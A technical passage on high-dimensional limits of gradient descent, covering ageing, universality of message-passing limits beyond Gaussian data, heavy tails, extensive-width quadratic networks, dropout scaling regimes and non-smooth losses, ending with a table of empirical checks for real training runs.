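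Even without any instability, a system can keep running beyond the time over which its limit describes it, because it slows down indefinitely. The longer it has been running, the longer it takes to move a given distance, which physicists call ageing.

An example that one can solve uses the symmetric Gaussian matrix $W$ from the section on message passing. Let $v$ be a vector of length $\sqrt d$ that starts in a random direction and follows the gradient of $\frac12v^\top Wv$ on the sphere. Then $v^t$ is $e^{tW}v^0$, rescaled to length $\sqrt d$. The eigenvalues of $W$ follow the semicircle law on $[-2,2]$, so for large $u$

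$$\frac1d\,(v^0)^\top e^{uW}v^0\;\longrightarrow\;\int e^{ux}\,\frac{\sqrt{4-x^2}}{2\pi}\,dx\;\approx\;\frac{e^{2u}}{2\sqrt\pi\,u^{3/2}} .$$

The correlation between two large times $s$ and $t$ uses this expression at $u=t+s$, divided by the square roots of its values at $2t$ and $2s$. The exponentials cancel, and what remains is

$$C(t,s)\approx\Big(\frac{2\sqrt{ts}}{t+s}\Big)^{3/2}.$$

The correlation between the vector at times $s$ and $t$ depends only on the ratio $t/s$. Between times $s$ and $2s$ it falls to about 0.915, so the mean squared displacement per coordinate is $2(1-0.915)\approx0.17$, whether $s$ is 100 or a million. In the limit $d\to\infty$ the vector therefore never converges, although it moves less and less over intervals of fixed length.

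At finite $d$, the flow settles on the top eigenvector after a time of order $d^{2/3}$, because the gap between the two largest eigenvalues is of order $d^{-2/3}$. The mean squared displacement between times $s$ and $2s$ therefore tends to 0.17 if $d$ goes to infinity before $s$, and to 0 if $s$ goes to infinity first. For $d=1000$, the prediction starts to fail around $t=100$.

This landscape has no bad local minima. A glassy landscape has very many, and the order in which the limits are taken can affect the loss itself. In Cugliandolo and Kurchan's solution of the spherical $p$-spin model with $p\ge3$, the energy levels off above its true minimum when the dimension goes to infinity first. With noise, a finite system can eventually cross the barriers and reach a lower energy, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the dimension.

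It is unclear how often learning problems behave this way. Celentano and colleagues prove that some fixed points of the DMFT equations correspond to stationary points of a variational problem, and some of these should describe the end of training. They leave open when this happens, and note that statistical physics predicts other kinds of long-time behaviour in nonconvex problems. One can look for ageing in a simulation by plotting $\frac1d\|\theta^{2t}-\theta^t\|^2$ against $t$ at several system sizes. The curve falls to zero at a time that does not depend on size if training converges, and has a plateau that gets longer with size if it ages.

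## Data and architectures for which the limit changes or fails

Most of the theorems so far assume a data matrix with independent entries of mean zero and equal variance. They also assume a smooth loss, and a width that either stays fixed or is the only size that grows. Hardly any real training run satisfies all of these conditions. Some of them only make the proofs easier, but others determine which equations the limit obeys, or whether such a limit exists.

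### Replacing Gaussian features by other independent ones

In 2010 Bayati and Montanari called it an outstanding open problem to find the class of matrices for which state evolution holds. Much of the progress since then uses a replacement argument that Lindeberg invented for the central limit theorem.

Let $x$ be a fresh sample whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, let $g$ be a Gaussian sample with the same mean and variances, and let $u$ be a fixed vector of length 1. To compare $\mathbb E f(u^\top x)$ with $\mathbb E f(u^\top g)$ for a smooth $f$, swap the entries of $x$ for those of $g$ one at a time, and expand $f$ to third order in the entry that changes. The first- and second-order terms cancel on average because the means and variances match. Each swap therefore costs at most order $|u_j|^3$, and

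$$\big|\mathbb E f(u^\top x)-\mathbb E f(u^\top g)\big|\le C\sum_{j=1}^d|u_j|^3 .$$

If every $u_j$ is about $1/\sqrt d$, the right side is about $1/\sqrt d$. If $u$ has a single nonzero entry, it is $C$, and the bound is useless. The fourth moment shows that this is not an artefact of the proof:

$$\mathbb E\big[(u^\top x)^4\big]=3+\big(\mathbb E[x_1^4]-3\big)\sum_ju_j^4 .$$

For features equal to $\pm1$, this is $3-2/d$, close to the Gaussian value of 3, when $u$ is spread evenly over the coordinates, but it is 1 when $u$ points along one coordinate.

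*Universality of high-dimensional scaling limits of stochastic gradient descent* (Gheissari and Jagannath, 2025) applies this to one-pass SGD, where each sample is independent of the current parameters. The main step is to show that a parameter vector that starts spread over its coordinates stays that way for any number of steps proportional to $d$. The overlaps between learned and true parameters then follow the same equations as for Gaussian data. The result requires the loss to have three derivatives of at most polynomial growth and the features to have enough finite moments, 24 for logistic regression.

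If training reuses the data, the parameters depend on the samples, so one has to swap the entries of the whole data matrix and follow each swap through all the iterations. An average over coordinates depends on a single entry only at order $1/d$. The cube of an entry is of order $d^{-3/2}$, so over $nd$ entries the total change is of order

$$nd\cdot d^{-3/2}\cdot\frac1d=\frac\delta{\sqrt d}.$$

Dwivedi and Kim (2026) turn this count into a proof for AMP in *Universality of approximate message passing under a fourth-moment tail condition*. If the entries are draws from one distribution, a finite fourth moment is enough. Their distributions may also differ, as long as they share the mean and variance and their fourth powers are uniformly integrable. The result covers averages of functions that grow at most quadratically in the whole tuple of iterates, and therefore gives $W_2$ convergence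 in probability. It does not immediately extend to gradient descent, because its update functions depend only on the latest iterate, while the reduction of gradient descent to AMP uses all the earlier ones. Nishiyama and Imaizumi rely on a theorem with a different moment condition, from *Universality of Approximate Message Passing algorithms and tensor networks* by Wang, Zhong and Fan (2022). According to Dwivedi and Kim, that condition allows some sparse matrices that theirs excludes, and excludes some power-law entries that theirs allows.

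The matrix entries do not always need to be fully independent. *Universality of Approximate Message Passing with Semi-Random Matrices* (2022) proves a $W_2$ limit theorem for matrices with much less randomness, such as those with random signs on their rows or columns and no large entries. However, *On Universality of Non-Separable Approximate Message Passing Algorithms* (2025) shows that when the update functions mix coordinates, as an image denoiser does, the usual continuity conditions on these functions do not guarantee universality, even for independent entries.

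The theory requires features with zero mean. If each feature's mean equals its standard deviation, as it might for raw pixel values, the largest eigenvalue of $X^\top X$ is about $n$ instead of $(1+\sqrt\delta)^2$. With $n=2000$ and $d=1000$, that is 2000 instead of 5.8, and gradient descent diverges at learning rates that are safe under the theory. Subtracting the mean from each feature fixes this.

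Uncorrelated features do not guarantee that $u^\top x$ is approximately Gaussian either. If each Gaussian sample is multiplied by its own random factor $s$, with $s^2$ equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, as if images differed in contrast, the features still have mean zero, equal variances and no correlations. But for every unit vector $u$, however evenly its weight is spread across the features, $u^\top x$ is now a mixture of two Gaussians with fourth moment 3.75, compared with 3 for a standard Gaussian. Gheissari and Jagannath also call independence of the noise in the features essential to their argument.

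Universality also applies only to the limit, not to the fluctuations around it. Near a saddle, where the overlap $q$ is of order $1/\sqrt d$, the fluctuations can be as large as the limit. Gheissari and Jagannath prove this for a single neuron and features with a nonzero third moment. The skewness adds a term of order $1/\sqrt d$ to the velocity of the overlap, so for $Q=\sqrt d\,q$ the equation near the saddle is roughly $\dot Q=\kappa Q+c$ plus noise, with $c=0$ for Gaussian data. Without the noise, the solution grows like $(Q(0)+c/\kappa)e^{\kappa t}$. If $Q(0)$ is a standard Gaussian and $c/\kappa=1$, the overlap ends up positive in 84% of runs, compared with 50% for Gaussian data.

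Han (2025), in *Long-time dynamics and universality of nonconvex gradient descent*, shows that when the number of samples per dimension, $\delta$, is large, gradient descent stays close to gradient descent on the population loss for Gaussian data, whatever the distribution of the features. This universality can hold for long training times. The error is of order $1/\sqrt{\min(d,\delta)}$, up to logarithms and a factor that depends on the training time. For phase retrieval, where the labels are $(x^\top\theta^*)^2$, Han proves universality from a random start when $\delta$ is much larger than $d$, which means far more than a million samples when $d=1000$. In simulations with fewer samples, the distribution of the features appears to matter.

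### Unequal variances and correlated features

Dwivedi and Kim show that the limit can change even if the variances of the entries are right on average. For example, let half of the features have variance $1.5/d$ and the other half $0.5/d$. This case still has a limit, but it differs from the one for equal variances. If the labels are pure noise, the mean squared change in the coordinates after the first gradient step is three times as large in the first group as in the second, so the histogram of these changes is a mixture of two Gaussians. The higher-variance features also contribute more to the predictions, whose variance is 1.25 times the value for equal variances.

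The general form is easiest to see for Gaussian features with covariance $\Sigma/d$, where the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ average 1. Rotate to the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, so that each coordinate has its own eigenvalue $a$. The argument that adds one coordinate to the system then gives, without weight decay,

$$\dot\theta_a^t=-a\Big(\Gamma^t\theta_a^t+\int_0^tR_\ell(t,s)\,\theta_a^s\,ds+R_\ell(t,*)\,\theta_a^*\Big)+\sqrt a\,u^t .$$

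The prediction on a fresh sample has covariance $\mathbb E[a\,\theta_a^t\theta_a^s]$, where the expectation is also over $a$. The response in the prediction equation also gains a factor $a$. The covariance enters Panahi's limit for Gaussian mixtures in the same places, with a separate matrix for each class.

So the limit depends on the joint distribution of $a$ and $\theta_a^*$, not on the eigenvalues alone. For example, in linear regression with unlimited data and no label noise, a coordinate's error decays as $e^{-at}$. Suppose half of the eigenvalues are 1.9 and the other half are 0.1. At $t=1$, the test error is 2% of its initial value if the target depends only on the strong features, and 82% if it depends only on the weak ones. Equal variances would give 14%. If the target depends on both, the error falls quickly at first and then slowly, which the equations for equal variances cannot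 reproduce at any learning rate.

### Heavy tails and concentrated signals

A few extreme data entries can spoil the mean square of the parameters while nearly all coordinates still match the limit. Suppose that $|\sqrt d\,x_{ij}|$ exceeds a large value $z$ with probability of order $z^{-3}$, so the variance is finite but the fourth moment is not. The largest of the $nd$ entries of $X$ is then of order $d^{2/3}/\sqrt d=d^{1/6}$ instead of tending to zero. Call it $x_{ij}$, and run gradient descent from zero on squared loss, with a learning rate of order one:

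- The first step moves coordinate $j$ by order $x_{ij}=d^{1/6}$.
- The prediction on sample $i$ is then of order $x_{ij}^2=d^{1/3}$.
- The second step moves coordinate $j$ by order $x_{ij}^3=d^{1/2}$.

After two steps, this one coordinate adds order one to the mean square, so $W_2$ convergence fails. After one more multiplication, it also shifts the predictions on all the other samples by order one.

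Gradient flow does not have this problem. A large $x_{ij}$ makes coordinate $j$ fit sample $i$ quickly and settle near $y_i/x_{ij}$, which is small. The Marchenko–Pastur law needs only a finite variance, and for $t>0$ the formulas for the regression errors contain the eigenvalue $x$ only inside bounded functions. With random labels and targets, the formulas therefore remain correct, although the assumptions of Celentano and colleagues exclude such data.

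A signal concentrated in a few coordinates violates a different assumption, that the second moments of $\theta^*$ converge, as in the earlier example of a single coordinate of size $\sqrt d$. The effect on the loss depends on the features. Rotation doesn't change the distribution of Gaussian features, so without a coordinatewise penalty the loss depends on the length of $\theta^*$ and not on how the signal is spread across coordinates.

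When the features are not Gaussian, the direction of the signal can matter. In phase retrieval with features $\pm1/\sqrt d$, if the whole signal is in the first coordinate, $\theta_1^*=\sqrt d$, every label is exactly 1 and no algorithm can learn anything from the data. With Gaussian features, or with the same signal spread over many coordinates, the labels have variance close to 2. Gheissari and Jagannath prove a related failure in phase retrieval for a concentrated starting vector, where the loss curves depend on the distribution of the features even if all the initial overlaps agree.

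### Width that grows with the dimension

In the DMFT limit, each particle has one weight per neuron. If the width grows in proportion to $d$, the $d$ particles lie in a space whose dimension also grows, and their empirical distribution no longer has a useful limit.

Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, study this regime for neurons that square their input. The network that generates the labels and the one in training both have a width proportional to $d$, and the number of samples is proportional to $d^2$. If the columns of $W$ are the neurons' weight vectors divided by $\sqrt m$, the network's output is linear in the matrix $Z=WW^\top$:

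$$f(x)=\operatorname{Tr}(AZ),\qquad A=\frac{xx^\top-I}{\sqrt d}.$$

Their limit is only partly low-dimensional. The prediction on a typical sample follows a scalar equation, but the weights remain a $d\times m$ matrix, driven by a random matrix and by a memory of past values of $Z$. With unlimited data and no penalty, the noise and memory disappear and

$$\dot W=2\,(Z^*-WW^\top)\,W,$$

where $Z^*$ is the matrix behind the labels. To see why a few summary functions are no longer enough, try to follow the trace of $Z$:

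$$\frac d{dt}\operatorname{Tr}Z=4\operatorname{Tr}(Z^*Z)-4\operatorname{Tr}Z^2,\qquad \frac d{dt}\operatorname{Tr}Z^2=8\operatorname{Tr}(Z^*Z^2)-8\operatorname{Tr}Z^3 .$$

Each equation involves a higher power. At fixed width, the inner products between the neurons of the two networks close the system, but here their number grows like $d^2$. Martin and colleagues believe, but do not prove, that no finite set of functions can replace the matrix equation and still give the test error.

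Several steps are heuristic. The derivation of the dynamical equations uses a path-integral calculation from physics, and the analysis of late training assumes that the system settles into a steady state, which reduces the dynamics to a simpler flow. The results about that flow are proved.

Martin and colleagues also replace $A$ by a symmetric Gaussian matrix with the same mean and covariance. The entries of $A$ are uncorrelated but far from independent, since $d$ numbers determine all of them. For three different indices, the product $(x_ix_j)(x_jx_k)(x_kx_i)$ has mean 1, whereas for independent entries it would be 0. The replacement is still plausible, because $\operatorname{Tr}(AZ)$ is a sum over the eigenvectors of $Z$ and is close to Gaussian when many of them contribute. The replacement would be wrong for a $Z$ with a single nonzero eigenvalue. They conjecture that the two models have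 the same limiting dynamics and support this with simulations, mostly at $d=100$.

### Dropout and sparse updates

The coupling proof for wide networks needs every neuron to update often, which dropout can prevent. At each step, dropout keeps each neuron with probability $q$, multiplies the outputs of the kept neurons by $1/q$, and updates only those neurons. In *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime*, Chizat, Marion and Yesbay determine which limit results as the width $m$ grows and the learning rate $\varepsilon$ and keep rate $q$ vary with $m$.

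The ratio $\varepsilon/q$ and the product $mq$ determine the outcome. The ratio is both the average training time between updates of the same neuron and the learning rate of each update. The product is the average number of active neurons per step. Below, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants.

| Scaling as $m\to\infty$ | Limit |
| --- | --- |
| $\varepsilon$ and $q$ fixed | At each step a random fraction $q$ of the neurons take a gradient step of size $\varepsilon/q$ |
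| $\varepsilon\to0$, $\varepsilon/q\to0$, $mq\to\infty$ | The usual mean-field flow, with no effect of dropout |
| $\varepsilon\to0$, $\varepsilon/q\to0$, $mq\to1/\beta$ | The mean-field flow with an extra penalty, $\beta/2$ times the sum of a neuron's squared outputs on the training set |
| $\varepsilon\to0$, $\varepsilon/q\to\alpha$, $mq\to\infty$ | Each neuron takes gradient steps of size $\alpha$ at its own random times, on average once per time $\alpha$ |
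| $\varepsilon\to0$, $\varepsilon/q\to\alpha$, $mq\to1/\beta$ | Conjecture: random jumps that also depend on which few neurons are active |
| $\varepsilon/q\to\infty$ | Degenerate: only a vanishing fraction of neurons move within a fixed time |
| $mq\to0$ | Degenerate: almost every step has no active neuron |

With 10,000 neurons, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $q=0.5$, the ratio $\varepsilon/q$ is 0.02 and about 5000 neurons are active, so the usual flow should be a good approximation. The dropout penalty remains only if the learning rate is at most of order $1/m$, which is impractically small, although much of the literature uses this penalty to explain dropout. Adding the penalty to the loss explicitly has the same effect without small steps. In an experiment on two classes of MNIST digits, masking neurons only in the backward pass, which produces no penalty, did almost as well as ordinary dropout.

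If the neurons jump at random times, a fraction $e^{-t/\alpha}$ of them still have their initial weights at time $t$. For $\alpha=1$ and $t=1$ this fraction is 37%, so the histogram of displacements has a spike at zero that no smooth flow would produce. The theorem for this case proves convergence in Wasserstein-1 distance only at each fixed time, so it does not cover the joint distribution of the weights at several times. For the first three scalings in the table, Chizat and colleagues prove convergence of the neurons' whole paths. All these results assume that a neuron's output is a bounded function of its weights, which for ordinary networks requires bounded output weights.

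### Jumps, kinks and fast growth

The proofs differentiate the loss gradient $\ell$ several times. A bounded first derivative keeps nearby trajectories close, the AMP correction and the response functions are average derivatives, and the replacement argument uses third-order expansions. The limit, however, contains derivatives only as averages, and the average derivative of a function with a jump is finite if its argument has a bounded density. For $\operatorname{sign}(v)$, this average is twice the density of $v$ at zero.

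This explains why the logistic regression of Nishiyama and Imaizumi agreed with the limit equations even though its labels, $\operatorname{sign}(x^\top\theta^*+z)$, are discontinuous. For gradient flow, smoothing the labels extends the theorem to this case. The logistic gradient is $1/(1+e^{-r})-(1+y)/2$, which is smooth in the prediction and linear in the label. Replacing the labels by $\tanh((x^\top\theta^*+z)/h)$ noticeably changes only a fraction of order $h$ of them, so the root-mean-square change in the labels is of order $\sqrt h$. The parameters at a fixed time therefore change by at most order $\sqrt h$ per coordinate, uniformly in $d$. The theorem applies to the smoothed labels for every $h$, and letting $h$ go to zero after $d$ goes to infinity gives a limit for the original ones.

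The problem is more serious when the gradient jumps as a function of the prediction itself. For the absolute error, the gradient is $\operatorname{sign}(r-y)$, so gradient flow moves the prediction towards the label from both sides, and many samples can reach $r=y$ and stay there. The density at the jump is then infinite, and so is the curvature term $\Gamma$. Gradient flow still exists because the loss is convex, but its limit would need different equations. With a fixed learning rate, these predictions keep oscillating around their labels.

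Training can also break down if $\ell$ grows too fast. An example is phase retrieval with loss $\frac12(r^2-y)^2$, full-batch gradient descent and $\eta/\delta=0.05$. Among a million samples, the largest initial prediction is about 5. If that sample's label is 1, and we count only its influence on its own prediction, the prediction becomes $-7$, 27 and $-1853$ over the next three steps. This sample alone then adds 3.4 to the mean squared prediction. Smoothing the loss would not help because it is already smooth, and more data would make such a sample more likely.

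### Checks for a real run

Most of these failures can be detected empirically. To test independence, one can train on many independent datasets and record the average over coordinates of some function of the weights. As the first section showed, the variance of this average across datasets gives the mean covariance between two coordinates, so one need not compute the covariance of each pair. The test should cover $\theta_j^2$ as well as $\theta_j$, because a random scale common to all coordinates leaves them uncorrelated but correlates their squares.

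One can test whether mass is escaping by computing the share of the squared norm in the largest 1% of coordinates, which is about 8.5% for a Gaussian histogram. The second moment should also be stable as $d$ grows. A metric with fourth powers needs a stable fourth moment too, because convergence in Wasserstein distance of order $p$ includes convergence of the $p$-th moment, as *Approximate Message Passing algorithms for rotationally invariant matrices* (2020) notes.

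| Condition | Symptom if it fails | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No random quantity common to all coordinates | Histograms differ between runs at every size | Mean covariance of $\theta_j$ and of $\theta_j^2$ across repeated datasets, which should shrink as $d$ grows |
| Centred features | Divergence at learning rates the theory considers safe | Largest eigenvalue of $X^\top X$ before and after subtracting the mean |
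| Equal variances, no correlations | Fast initial progress, then a slow tail | Eigenvalues of the feature covariance, and the share of the target along each eigenvector |
| Independence within a sample | Predictions on fresh data are not Gaussian | Histogram of $x^\top\theta$ on fresh samples |
| Light tails and a spread-out signal | Typical coordinates fit but the loss does not | Share of the squared norm in the top 1% of coordinates, and stability of second moments as $d$ doubles |
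| Fixed width, for limits in terms of coordinates | The predicted curve keeps changing as width and dimension grow together | Agreement across sizes at fixed width, then at a fixed ratio of width to dimension |
| Frequent updates of every neuron | A spike of neurons at their initial weights | $\varepsilon/q$, and the number of active neurons per step |
| Smooth loss of moderate growth | Predictions that jump across their labels, or a few that explode | Halve the learning rate, smooth the kink, and track the largest prediction |
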